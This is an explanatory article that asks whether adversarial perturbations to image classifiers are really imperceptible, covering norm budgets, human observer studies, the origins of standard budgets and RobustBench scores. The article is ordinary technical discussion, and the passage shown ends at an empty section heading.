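# Judging the Claim That Adversarial Perturbations Are Imperceptible: Evidence in Papers and Benchmarks

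## What it means to call a perturbation imperceptible

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still label it correctly. Most of the research concerns photographs. An attacker adds a faint pattern to the pixels of a picture that an image classifier labels correctly, and the classifier then mislabels it. This pattern is the perturbation, and papers routinely call it imperceptible.

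The practice of calling these perturbations "adversarial" and "imperceptible" goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). In one set of examples, they altered photographs of various things so that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled every one of them "ostrich". For an image x, they looked for the smallest perturbation r that would make the classifier f return a wrong label l of their choosing. That is, they minimised the length of r, subject to f(x + r) = l and to every pixel staying within its legal range. They were less exact about how visible the results were, writing "hardly perceptible" in the abstract, "imperceptible" in the introduction and "visually hard to distinguish" in the results. These wordings make different claims, because a person can find two images hard to distinguish and still distinguish them.

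*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a broader definition of an adversarial example, which covers any input that an attacker designs to make a model err, whether or not it resembles another input. Such an input may have no original, in which case there is no change to judge as visible or imperceptible.

### Pixels, norms and the budget

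A colour image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and each is a whole number from 0 to 255. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, has 3,072 numbers. An image from ImageNet, a much larger collection, has 150,528 after the usual crop to 224 by 224 pixels. A perturbation δ of an image is a list of the same length that gives the amount to add to each number.

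A norm reduces that list to a single size, given by the general formula ‖δ‖p = (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p). With p = 2, this is the ℓ2 norm, or ordinary straight-line length. As p grows, the largest entry dominates, and in the limit the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one number. The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum allowed value of the chosen norm, and a norm-bounded attack must stay within it. Papers usually rescale brightness to the range 0 to 1, so a budget of eight brightness steps appears as 8/255, or about 0.031.

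Suppose an orange pixel has red 200, green 120 and blue 4. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, red can range from 192 to 208, green from 112 to 128, and blue from 0 to 12, since it cannot go below zero. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an early and simple attack, works out whether raising or lowering each number would increase the model's error, then moves it the full eight steps in that direction. The pixel might become 208, 112, 12. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and pulls the result back inside the budget after each one, so its values can stop short of the edge. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran both attacks at 8/255 and measured a mean squared error of about 59 for FGSM and 35 for PGD, which means root-mean-square changes of roughly 7.7 and 5.9 steps under the same budget.

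An ℓ2 budget limits the overall size of a perturbation but lets the attacker choose how to distribute it across the image. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, allows a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. An attacker could use it to change one of an image's 3,072 pixel values by 127 steps on the 0–255 scale, half the range, or to change all of them by 2.3 steps each.

Neither norm depends on where in the picture the changes fall. Under either norm, brightening a mid-grey image evenly by eight steps is as large a change as overlaying a checkerboard that moves neighbouring pixels eight steps in opposite directions. There is no obvious reason why the eye should treat the two alike. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) argued that for a norm to stand in for visibility, there must be one value of p and, for every image, a threshold such that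 a typical observer sees no difference below it and sees one at or above it. Their observers' answers contradicted this for every p. Even if the condition held, the threshold could differ between images, so one ε would not necessarily suit a whole dataset.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack within a stated budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines it over all perturbations in the allowed set. Evaluators can't try them all, so they run strong attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack finds perturbations within the budget that make it misclassify 300 of those. Its robust accuracy is then at most 60%, because a better attack could only lower the figure. This calculation doesn't involve anyone looking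 at the images. Croce and colleagues justify the budgets on the grounds that the true label should stay the same within them, but that doesn't establish whether people can see the change.

Unrestricted attacks set no limit on the perturbation's norm. They recolour an image, change its textures or regenerate it with a generative model, and the attacker hopes the result still looks natural.

### Four claims under one word

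When a paper calls a perturbation imperceptible, it may mean any of the following.

- (a) Observers cannot tell the altered image from its original when they see the two side by side.
- (b) Observers who see the altered image alone do not notice a change.
- (c) Observers notice something, such as a colour cast or some grain, but do not suspect tampering.
- (d) Observers still give the image its right label. The usual name for this is label preservation.

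Claim (a) is the most demanding, and the others mostly follow from it. If people cannot tell two images apart, they will react to both in much the same way, including how they label them. The other claims do not imply (a), and even (b) does not guarantee (d). If someone seamlessly retouches a handwritten 3 into an 8, nobody will suspect the image was altered, but everybody will label it 8 instead of 3.

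A perturbation can preserve the label without meeting any other standard of imperceptibility. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who wants to stream a pay-per-view boxing match past an automated system that detects copies. Cropping the picture heavily or re-filming a television screen may work. Viewers see at once that someone has tampered with the video, but they don't mind, because it is still the fight they wanted to watch. Liu and colleagues report figures for a cruder alteration of still images, a square patch covering about 6% of the pixels. Observers flagged it 98.9% of the time beside the original and 98.6% of the time without any reference, though a patch that small will leave most pictures recognisable.

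The Instagram filter Nashville, which Liu and colleagues also tested, is the best example of a change that is plain beside the original but much less so without it. Observers who were shown both versions said that they differed 98.6% of the time. Other observers saw the filtered image without its original and flagged it in only 33 to 39% of their answers. So (a) fails completely, while (b) seems to hold for most viewers. But theَ second group was asked whether the image looked benign or suspicious. A participant who saw nothing odd would answer "benign", and so would one who noticed the tint and attributed it to a photo filter, so the figure cannot separate (b) from (c). A rate of about a third is also not negligible, although observers in those conditions flagged 12 to 24% of untouched images as well.

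*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses a cleaner question for (b). In its study, 330 people recruited online looked at 50 images one at a time and said whether each was perturbed. They had first seen one clean image and one "highly perturbed" image, at 8/255. Viewers who know what to look for should do better than unwarned ones, so a perturbation they miss has passed a fairly hard version of the test.

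A paper may also call a change imperceptible when its evidence shows only that the altered image looks natural. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) makes large changes to colour and texture, and describes the texture changes as imperceptible. In its user study, people saw each altered image together with its original for three seconds and were asked which was the realistic one. They chose the altered image 47.6% of the time for the colour attack and 43.3% for the texture attack, where 50% would mean no preference. This is decent evidence that the images look natural, but not that the changes are invisible, because a viewer can see that a wall is green in one picture and brown in the other without knowing which colour it really was.

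The definition in *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for observer studies of unrestricted attacks, does separate labels from visibility. It requires the most common human label to be the same for the original and the altered image, which is (d). It also asks people to rate how modified each image looks on its own. The average rating for altered images may differ from the average for unaltered ones by no more than a tolerance Δ, set at 0.2 in the paper's analysis. This is a version of (b) with a numerical threshold. Another merit is that it compares altered images with the dataset's actual contents rather than an ideal natural photograph, since many untouched ImageNet pictures have odd lighting and compression marks.

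The claim a paper needs depends on whom the attacker has to get past. An inspector who holds the original files can make the comparison in (a), but Sen and colleagues point out that inspectors in real applications may not have the original. An advertisement that hides a command for a voice assistant only has to sound innocent to the people in the room, so (c) is enough, and the boxing pirate needs only (d).

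Even (d) needs some checking. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues took perturbations that fool many different models and showed the perturbed images to people under time pressure. The perturbations influenced the labels people gave.

### Detection rate, false alarm rate and d′

In the simplest observer study, people view altered images, and the detection rate is the share they call altered. This rate is close to useless on its own because it depends on both what people can see and how readily they say "altered". Interpreting it also requires the false alarm rate, which is the share of unaltered images that the same people call altered.

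The rate at which observers detect altered images has to be compared with the rate at which they call unaltered images altered. Suppose observers look at 100 altered and 100 unaltered images in random order, and label 60 images in each group as altered. The 60% detection rate is not evidence that they can see the perturbation, because they gave the same answer equally often when there was none.

The standard way to combine the two rates is the sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime"):

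d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. In the invented study, d′ = 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so the observers cannot tell altered images from unaltered ones. If they had labeled only 10 of the unaltered images as altered, the same 60% detection rate would have given d′ = 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53, which indicates a clearly visible change.

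A low detection rate can be just as misleading. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, describe an observer whose eyesight stays the same but whose willingness to say "yes" varies, giving false alarm rates of 2.5%, 10% or 40%. At d′ = 1, the formula gives detection rates of 17%, 39% and 77% respectively. Researchers who tested an attack on cautious observers could report the 17% as evidence that their perturbations are hard to see.

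Real data show the same effect. In *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024) had 44 fingerprint examiners and 44 novices judge whether pairs of prints came from the same finger. The examiners recognised 77% of the true matches and the novices 70%, so on that measure alone the examiners look only slightly better. But the examiners declared a match for 12% of the pairs from different fingers, and the novices for 52%. The pooled figures give a d′ of about 1.9 for the examiners and 0.5 for the novices.

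The formula gives no finite d′ when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A common correction, which Robson and colleagues use, replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of images used to calculate that rate. With 20 unaltered images, an observer who never raises a false alarm is therefore assigned a false alarm rate of 2.5%. If a study includes no unaltered images, d′ can't be calculated because there is no false alarm rate.

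### Just-noticeable differences and forced choice

Vision researchers often ask how large a change must be before people see it. *Localization of Just Noticeable Difference for Image Compression* (2023) defines the just-noticeable difference as the minimum change in a stimulus "required to produce a noticeable difference in sensory experience". To measure this, work on image quality commonly sets one just-noticeable difference at the lowest distortion that observers have a 50% chance of perceiving, according to *JPEG AIC2026* (Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues, 2026). A perturbation of exactly that size is therefore visible about half the time, and one slightly below it will still be visible to many people, so being below the just-noticeable difference does not make a perturbation imperceptible to everyone.

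One way to find the threshold is to let observers set it. Sen and colleagues had people increase a perturbation step by step with the arrow keys until the image became just noticeably different from the original. The method is quick, but like the detection rate, its result depends on what each observer counts as noticeable, and a cautious observer keeps pressing for longer.

Forced choice avoids most of this bias. The observer sees two images, one of them altered, and must say which one it is. Observers can't answer "neither", so those who see no difference have to guess, and will be right half the time. If they are right noticeably more often than that, something in the images was visible, even if they thought they were guessing. With two alternatives, the share of correct answers is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A d′ of 1 corresponds to 76% correct, the level that *How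 distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes*, a study of depth perception, uses as its just-noticeable difference. Forced choice needs more trials. Lesmes and colleagues cite work in which thresholds from yes/no questions varied only a quarter to a half as much for the same number of trials, but add that most laboratories still prefer forced choice because yes/no answers are prone to bias.

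A third answer option makes the method's error rates hard to interpret. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers saw pairs of face photographs, one original and one perturbed, and had to say which was perturbed or answer that both were the same. Volunteers who saw no difference were always wrong if they said so, but right about half the time if they picked a side. Chance performance therefore has no fixed value to compare the error rate against.

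Whether observers notice a perturbation also depends on how the images are presented. Researchers usually show the two images one after the other, side by side, or in a flicker test. An international standard for image compression uses the flicker test, which *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) describes. The observer sees the original next to a picture that keeps alternating between the original and the compressed version, and must pick the one that does not flicker. This gives compression researchers a strict, testable meaning for "visually lossless", a term close in meaning to "imperceptible". *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) reports that the flicker test was about twice as sensitive as side-by-side forced choice for JPEG images. A perturbation could therefore pass one test and fail the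 other, even with the same observers and files.

### A template for a testable claim

A claim of invisibility that a study could confirm or refute has roughly this form:

> Perturbations made to [images] by [attack] against [model], within [budget], are invisible to [observers] who view the perturbed images on [display], [with or without] the original, meaning that [measure of detection] stays below [level].

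The common phrase "imperceptible perturbations (ε = 8/255)" specifies only the perturbation budget. A complete claim also specifies the images, the attack and model, the observers, and the display conditions. The images matter because the same distortion can be invisible in a busy texture but noticeable on a smooth surface or a face, as Jenadeleh and colleagues note for compression. The attack and model together determine the perturbation's pattern, while the budget only limits its size. The description of the observers should include whether they have normal colour vision and whether anyone has told them what to look for. The display conditions include the method of presentation, the size of the image on the screen and the viewing time.

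Of the details that a claim of imperceptibility needs, papers most often omit how much detection still counts as imperceptible. No study can show that detection is exactly zero, so the claim has to state this level, and researchers have to choose it before collecting the data. They can then use an equivalence test, which can show that a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

With invented values, a complete claim might read as follows. The perturbations come from 40-step PGD against a standard ResNet-50 classifier, within an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, on a random sample of 300 ImageNet photographs. They are invisible to adults with normal colour vision who view the images at full size on a desktop monitor, beside the original and with no time limit. "Invisible" means that d′ in a forced choice stays below 0.2, or about 56% correct.

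## Tracing a paper's claim to its support

Hardly any paper states its claim as fully as that template, so an audit begins with the paper's own wording. Useful words to search for are "imperceptible", "invisible", "indistinguishable", "subtle", "stealthy" and "human eye". They usually appear in the abstract, the introduction, the definition of the attack and the captions, and the wording can change between these places, as it does in the paper by Szegedy and colleagues. It helps to copy out every version and note which of claims (a) to (d) each one makes.

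The next step is to find what the sentence rests on, which will be an example figure, a citation, an image-distance score, an observer study or nothing. If it is a citation, the auditor has to open the cited paper and start again there. An image-distance score, such as a norm or SSIM, measures how much the image changed. It supports a claim about visibility only if someone has shown that people can't see changes with that score in images of that kind. If it is an observer study, the auditor first checks whether the study covers the claim. If the observers judged tiny images of traffic signs at 4/255, their answers are little help with full-size photographs at 8/255.

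*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent example of support by citation. Its introduction describes an original and an altered picture so similar that "to the human eye they seem as two identical pictures", and credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing this. The support is therefore a set of example figures from 2013. This weak support probably does no harm here, because the paper then restates the claim as a very small distance between the two inputs, which doesn't depend on human eyesight. If a paper proposed an attack meant to get past human inspectors, the same sentence would need much more evidence.

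### How rarely papers test the claim

Sen and colleagues did this for 32 papers. Of these, 27 used pixel norms in their attacks, and all 27 had over 100 citations. About 20% of the 27 assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, about 50% used norms because other papers did, and the rest gave no reason. By this count, none of the 27 had evidence that its norm tracked what people see.

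In *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (2020), Sen, Zhu and colleagues write that many researchers readily admit to choosing these measures for mathematical convenience. Convenience is a reasonable basis for using a norm, since a norm is quick to compute and an attack can easily enforce a limit on it, but it doesn't justify calling the result imperceptible.

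The survey is small, covers heavily cited papers, and is several years old, but later reviews give a similar impression. Liu and colleagues, who went on to run a large user study, wrote in 2022 that attack papers rarely evaluate their claims of stealthiness. They identified only two attack papers that had used human evaluators and three that had measured similarity numerically, with one paper in both groups.

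Evidence of imperceptibility matters more for unrestricted attacks, because they have no perturbation budget to cite instead. Before collecting ratings for six such attacks, Fazlija and colleagues reviewed how earlier papers had judged their images. They name three papers that didn't evaluate image quality, six that relied on automated scores alone, and seven that asked human raters. In their view, none of the seven measured imperceptibility adequately. These papers are examples rather than a sample, so the counts can't be used to estimate what share of papers use human raters.

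There seems to be no comparable count for papers from 2025 and 2026. Fazlija and colleagues name two from 2025, one with human raters and one with only automated scores, which is far too few to estimate a rate or tell whether practice has improved. Anyone who relies on a recent paper therefore has to check that paper.

### Where the usual budgets come from

Half of the 27 papers had borrowed their norms from other papers, so it helps to trace those norms to their source. Three values recur in image research: 0.007 from the panda figure, 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 16/255 from ImageNet competitions. Researchers were already calling such changes imperceptible before any of the three appeared.

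Szegedy and colleagues reported the size of their smallest successful perturbations rather than setting a budget. Over 64 AlexNet photographs, the average distortion was 0.0065. If this is a root-mean-square change on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, as in their other experiments, it equals about 1.7 steps out of 255. Their evidence that people can hardly see such a change is a figure showing each original, its altered version and the difference between them magnified ten times, along with a link to the full-resolution files.

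The figure is better evidence than most, because they chose the examples strictly at random and did not select among them afterwards. But their claim covers more than the figure shows. They describe the altered images as "visually hard to distinguish" for every network they studied, including some that classified MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The average distortion on MNIST ranged from 0.058 to 0.14 (roughly 15 to 36 steps), depending on the network. That is about 9 to 22 times the average for the photographs, and a digit's plain background does little to hide it. They did not test observers on either kind of image.

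A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) summarised this result in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, writing that on some datasets, such as ImageNet, the differences had been "indistinguishable to the human eye". They were right to limit the statement to some datasets, but "hard to distinguish" had become "indistinguishable" without anyone running an experiment in between.

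#### The panda and one brightness step

The same paper contains the best-known picture in the field. Goodfellow and colleagues added an FGSM pattern with ε = 0.007 to a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet, an image classifier, then labelled it a gibbon. The pattern moved each pixel value by about one brightness step. According to the caption, 0.007 is the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet has converted the pixels to real numbers. This fits if the conversion spreads the 256 brightness levels over a range of width two, such as −1 to 1, where a step is about 0.0078. A reader who assumed a scale from 0 to 1, where a step is 1/255, or about 0.0039, would mistake the change for nearly two steps.

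Goodfellow and colleagues chose so small a number because of how images are stored. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, or one step, so a sensible classifier should not change its answer over smaller differences. This is a good argument about classifiers, but it doesn't address human eyesight. They also call the pattern "imperceptibly small", and at one step they are very likely right, since the observers Sen and colleagues tested several years later began to notice an FGSM pattern on a panda photograph at about four steps. But the storage argument doesn't support a budget of eight or sixteen steps.

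For MNIST digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25, about 64 steps, and gave a different justification in a footnote. Each pixel of a digit roughly means "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier ought to cope with changes of this size, and people can read the altered digits without difficulty. This is claim (d), label preservation, and it is probably true. The paper thus uses two budgets, one more than sixty times the other, for reasons unrelated to whether people can see the change.

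#### 8/255 on CIFAR-10

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) did much to establish the budget of 8/255 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, where they trained networks to withstand PGD. In their framework, a researcher chooses the set of perturbations an attacker may use, then trains the network against the worst one in that set. They wanted the set to capture "perceptual similarity between images", so they adopted an ℓ∞ limit, which they called a natural notion, and cited Goodfellow and colleagues for it. They added that better notions of perceptual similarity were an important direction for future research.

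The paper then sets the perturbation budget at 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10, and at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST, which is about 77 steps on the 255-step scale. It doesn't explain why CIFAR-10 gets 8 rather than 4 or 12, and the source it cites for the norm argued only for a change of one step. The paper's introduction nonetheless describes adversarial changes to images as imperceptible to a human.

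Mądry and colleagues discuss in two places when a perturbation is too large. They point out that with a budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture uniformly grey, so no classifier could succeed. After raising the ℓ2 budget on MNIST to 4.5, they judged from a sample of the images that even a human could be confused. Both remarks concern whether an image can still be labelled correctly, not whether people can see the change, and they did not test observers on that.

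They published their code and challenged other researchers to attack their networks, which probably helped standardize the budgets, since results are only comparable at the same budget. The convention now appears in software too. *Torchattacks* (2020), which presents a library of attacks, sets the budget to 8/255 in a usage example. A researcher who copies that example also copies its budget, and may never consider whether it suits the images. Liu and colleagues likewise used 8 as the default for the attacks in their study that need a budget.

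#### 16/255 on ImageNet

By 2016, a budget of 16 steps was in use for larger photographs. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) used it in a set of experiments on whether adversarial images still work after they are transformed. The paper also shows two photographs, a washer and a hamster, at several budgets, which lets readers see the change grow, but the experiments measured only how classifiers responded.

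A 2017 competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference then brought the number into wide use. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest, which Google Brain organised. Teams submitted attacks, which altered 5,000 ImageNet-like photographs, and defences, which tried to classify the results. The organisers set the perturbation size between 4 and 16 steps, according to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which describes the winning attacks. *CAAD 2018* (2018), which sets out competition rules with the same range, says the constraints on attacks were meant "to ensure the distortions were visually imperceptible" and to keep the computation practical.

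A range from 4 to 16 is a strange way to ensure that. If no pixel values are clipped, an FGSM perturbation of 16 steps has sixteen times the mean squared error of one of 4 steps, so the two are unlikely to be equally hard to see. Kurakin and colleagues are more careful in their own report and write only that in many cases a human observer may not notice the modification. They also say that perturbations from many methods look like high-frequency noise to a human observer, though they may mean the pattern displayed by itself.

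The contest organisers had a classifier label the clean photographs and then checked those labels by hand, but they did not inspect images when scoring attacks. They ranked attacks by how often they fooled defences, regardless of how the images looked, as long as the changes stayed within the limit. Nobody seems to have tested whether observers could see changes of 16 steps before the organisers adopted that limit.

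Researchers soon adopted the top of the range as a working value. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the defence that came first among 107 teams. Its developers trained it on 14 kinds of attack, all at 16 steps. This makes sense for a defender, because the largest permitted perturbation is the greatest threat. Later papers on transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds an image on one model and tries it on another, often keep 16/255 for ImageNet and still call the results imperceptible. The momentum method that won both attack tracks has a budget of 8/255 in *Torchattacks*, so researchers may run the same attack with either budget, depending on where they copied it from.

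### What an example figure can show

A figure that shows original images beside their altered versions is evidence only about those images. Suppose 30% of the images that an attack produces look altered. If the researchers draw five at random for the figure, the chance that all five look unaltered is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so roughly one such paper in six would print a figure with no visible changes.

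If five randomly drawn images all look clean, as many as 45% of the attack's images could still look altered, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 5% takes 59 random images with no visible changes. Few papers have room for that many, but a supplementary file does.

None of this arithmetic applies to hand-picked images. If 990 of 1,000 altered images look wrong, ten remain, and a figure needs only five. With enough images to choose from, a clean figure is compatible with any rate of visible changes short of 100%. Researchers needn't be dishonest, since it's natural to illustrate a method with its best-looking results. Many papers don't mention how they picked their examples, so unless a caption explains the selection, it's safest to assume the images were hand-picked.

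A random sample of successful attacks can reveal a problem that the success rate hides. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) tests a defence that simplifies an image, in this case with a filter that turns each pixel black or white. Its developers also wrote attacks designed to overcome the defence. One of these, which allows for randomness in the filter, succeeded in 28.5% to 46.5% of attempts, depending on which wrong label it aimed for. They then printed a random sample of the successes and described many of them as "unrecognizable and suspicious-looking". On average, the most altered pixel in each image had changed by about nine-tenths of the full brightness range or more. If the paper had shown five hand-picked examples instead, a reader might have concluded that the defence often fails without learning how heavily the attacker had to alter the images.

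Fazlija and colleagues found a related discrepancy in two of the published attacks they ran, both of which recolour parts of an image. The colour attack of Bhattad and colleagues tends to leave distinctive patches of colour, and Natural Color Fool often tints the whole picture. The sample images in the original papers show the same traits, but more mildly than the images Fazlija and colleagues generated, even though they used the settings from those papers.

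Fazlija and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the difference. The original researchers may have chosen their samples strategically, or the difference may come from the model under attack. The new comparison used a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, and an attack may have to change an image more to fool it. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, but running each attack on random images against the model from its original paper could. If the perturbations were still stronger than the published ones, selection would be the more likely cause. The second explanation matters for an audit even if every published sample was random, because a figure of images that fool a weak model would then be poor evidence about images that fool a strong one.

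A figure in a paper can also hide a perturbation. A photograph 224 pixels wide may occupy two centimetres of a page, and shrinking it averages neighbouring pixels. An alternating pattern of plus and minus eight steps, which might be visible at full size, can average out to almost nothing. Compression in the document can blur it further. An auditor should look at the image files at full size, and a reviewer can reasonably request them if they haven't been released.

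### Checking the released images and code

Even a well-supported budget is no use if the attack exceeds it. The clearest recent case involves the defence "ensemble everything everywhere", which Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, classifies the whole stack using several layers of a network, and combines the predictions. Jie Zhang and three co-authors attacked it and reported that its robust accuracy fell to near zero at a budget of 8/255.

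The attack had exceeded its budget of eight steps per pixel value. Fort (2025) traced the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* after failing to reproduce the result. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, and the code correctly kept every pixel value within eight steps of the image that started each round. But each new round started from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph, so the changes added up. In Fort's replication, the largest change was 8 steps after the first round, 15.8 after the second, 23.6 after the third and 30.5 after the fourth. Twenty rounds could take it to 160 steps, twenty times the stated budget, and one image that Fort prints had reached 83.

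The attackers confirmed the mistake within days and corrected their report. The new version, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), describes the bug and presents attacks that stay within 8/255. In tests on 100 images, these cut the defence's robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. Fort's preliminary figure for CIFAR-100 was more than 20%, measured on a stronger version of the model. The corrected results still support the original conclusion that the defence is much weaker than it first seemed, but not the near-zero accuracy first reported.

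At 83 steps the damage is obvious, so looking at a few outputs would have caught the error at its worst. Looking would be less reliable after two rounds, when the perturbation was almost twice its budget but still just under the 16 steps that competition organisers had treated as imperceptible. Reading the code might not have helped either, because the budget parameter was correct and the function that enforced it worked as intended. Only comparing the final images with the original photographs is sure to reveal such an error.

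Zhang and colleagues now recommend exactly that. One script runs the attack and saves the final images to disk, and a second, independent script tests the saved images against the original model and data. An auditor who has the files can do the same. The following checks take little time:

1. For each image, subtract the original from the altered version and find the largest change in any pixel value, in steps out of 255. Look at the maximum over the whole set, since an average can hide violations.
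2. Use the original as the model received it, after any cropping or resizing, and save everything in a format without lossy compression, such as PNG.
3. Find out which scale the code uses for ε. The panda's 0.007 shows how a change of scale can double a number. For CIFAR-10, Goodfellow and colleagues applied ε = 0.1 to data that they had already preprocessed, and nobody can convert that into brightness steps without the preprocessing code.
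4. Run the classifier again on the saved files. Attacks work with fractional pixel values and saving rounds them to whole steps, which, as Kurakin and colleagues note, is sometimes enough to defeat an attack that looks for the smallest possible change.
5. Draw 50 or more images at random, view them at full size beside their originals, and count how many look altered.

The first check has to use the final images, because some legitimate attacks exceed the budget during optimization. To help find a promising direction, one of the corrected attacks by Zhang and colleagues allows three times the budget for the first 30% of its steps and twice the budget for the next 30%, then shrinks to the proper limit. If someone modified the code to stop as soon as the model makes an error, it could save an image whose perturbation is far over the limit, even though the budget parameter is still set to 8/255.

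The fifth check relies on one person who knows what to look for, so it cannot replace an observer study. But it can refute a claim of invisibility, and it takes an afternoon at most. It may also reveal images in which the perturbation has altered what the picture seems to show.

Fort reports two such images from attacks that did stay within 8/255. One perturbation changed the model's answer from "house" to "road", and the other from "sea" to "mountain". When he showed the altered images to a lecture audience with a short list of classes to choose from, most people gave the same wrong answers as the model. This was an informal demonstration with two images he had selected, so it can't show how often 8/255 changes what people see. Zhang and colleagues found that some perturbations from their own attacks on this defence clearly resembled the wrong class, while others did not. But if Fort's audience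 saw a road where the original showed a house, then even claim (d) is false for that image, although the attack stayed within 8/255.

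## What RobustBench scores say about invisibility

RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 ranking uses the same budget of 8/255, and its leading model has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. This score is only loosely related to the share of images on which no invisible change can fool the model.

### How a model gets its score

Croce and colleagues set up leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and for ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. CIFAR-10 also has a leaderboard with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. So that standard attacks can test each classifier properly, they accept only classifiers that always give the same answer to the same image, have usable gradients (which an attacker uses to work out how each pixel value affects the model's error), and don't run an optimisation of their own before answering. They argue that defences that break these rules often make the usual attacks fail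 without making the model much harder to fool.

The score comes from AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that run one after another, each on the images that the model still labels correctly. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and differ in how they measure the model's error. FAB runs next and searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. Square Attack runs last and uses only the model's outputs, so it can succeed where misleading gradients cause the others to fail. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

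A short run in the RobustBench documentation by Croce and colleagues shows how robust accuracy is calculated. The model labelled 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly. The first version of PGD fooled it on 19 of those and the second on one more, which left 26 of the 50 images, a robust accuracy of 52%. The run used only these two attacks to save time. Under the full set of attacks, the same model has a robust accuracy of 59.53%.

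These are the highest scores on the four boards:

| Dataset | Budget | Highest robust accuracy | Same model without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the leading CIFAR-10 model at 8/255, which still held first place in April 2026. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues) reports slightly higher scores outside the leaderboard, also under AutoAttack: 74.97% and 86.06% for the two CIFAR-10 budgets and 44.07% for CIFAR-100.

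Since a better attack can lower any of these figures, RobustBench has a separate column for the best known robust accuracy, which is sometimes much lower than the original figure. One model fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% when someone added perturbations made on a related model. Another had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack cut to 18.50% and thirty restarts of Square Attack cut to 7.40%. A variant of Bartoldson and colleagues' network would rank first at 75.28%, but an attack adapted to its extra component lowered its score to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares RobustBench models with ordinarily trained ones, still lists this variant as the most robust CIFAR-10 model and gives the older score of 75.28%.

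One small network on the same leaderboard provably keeps its answer on 32.24% of the test images under any perturbation within 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two figures. The trade-off is that it labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

### The reason given for the budgets

For their perturbation budgets, Croce and colleagues write that they rely on thresholds "established in the literature" and "chosen such that the true label should stay the same" for any input of the kind the dataset contains. They did not derive the budgets from human eyesight. The requirement that the true label stay the same is claim (d), label preservation, and the literature is the chain of papers that passed on 8/255 without testing it on observers.

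RobustBench also ranks models on common corruptions, which are changes such as fog that can spoil a photograph without any attacker. Croce and colleagues write of these corruptions, "Unlike ℓp adversarial perturbations, they are not imperceptible." This implies that ℓp perturbations are imperceptible, but they give no evidence with the remark. The rankings don't depend on it, though it could lead readers to treat a score as protection against invisible attacks.

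### From the budget to invisible changes

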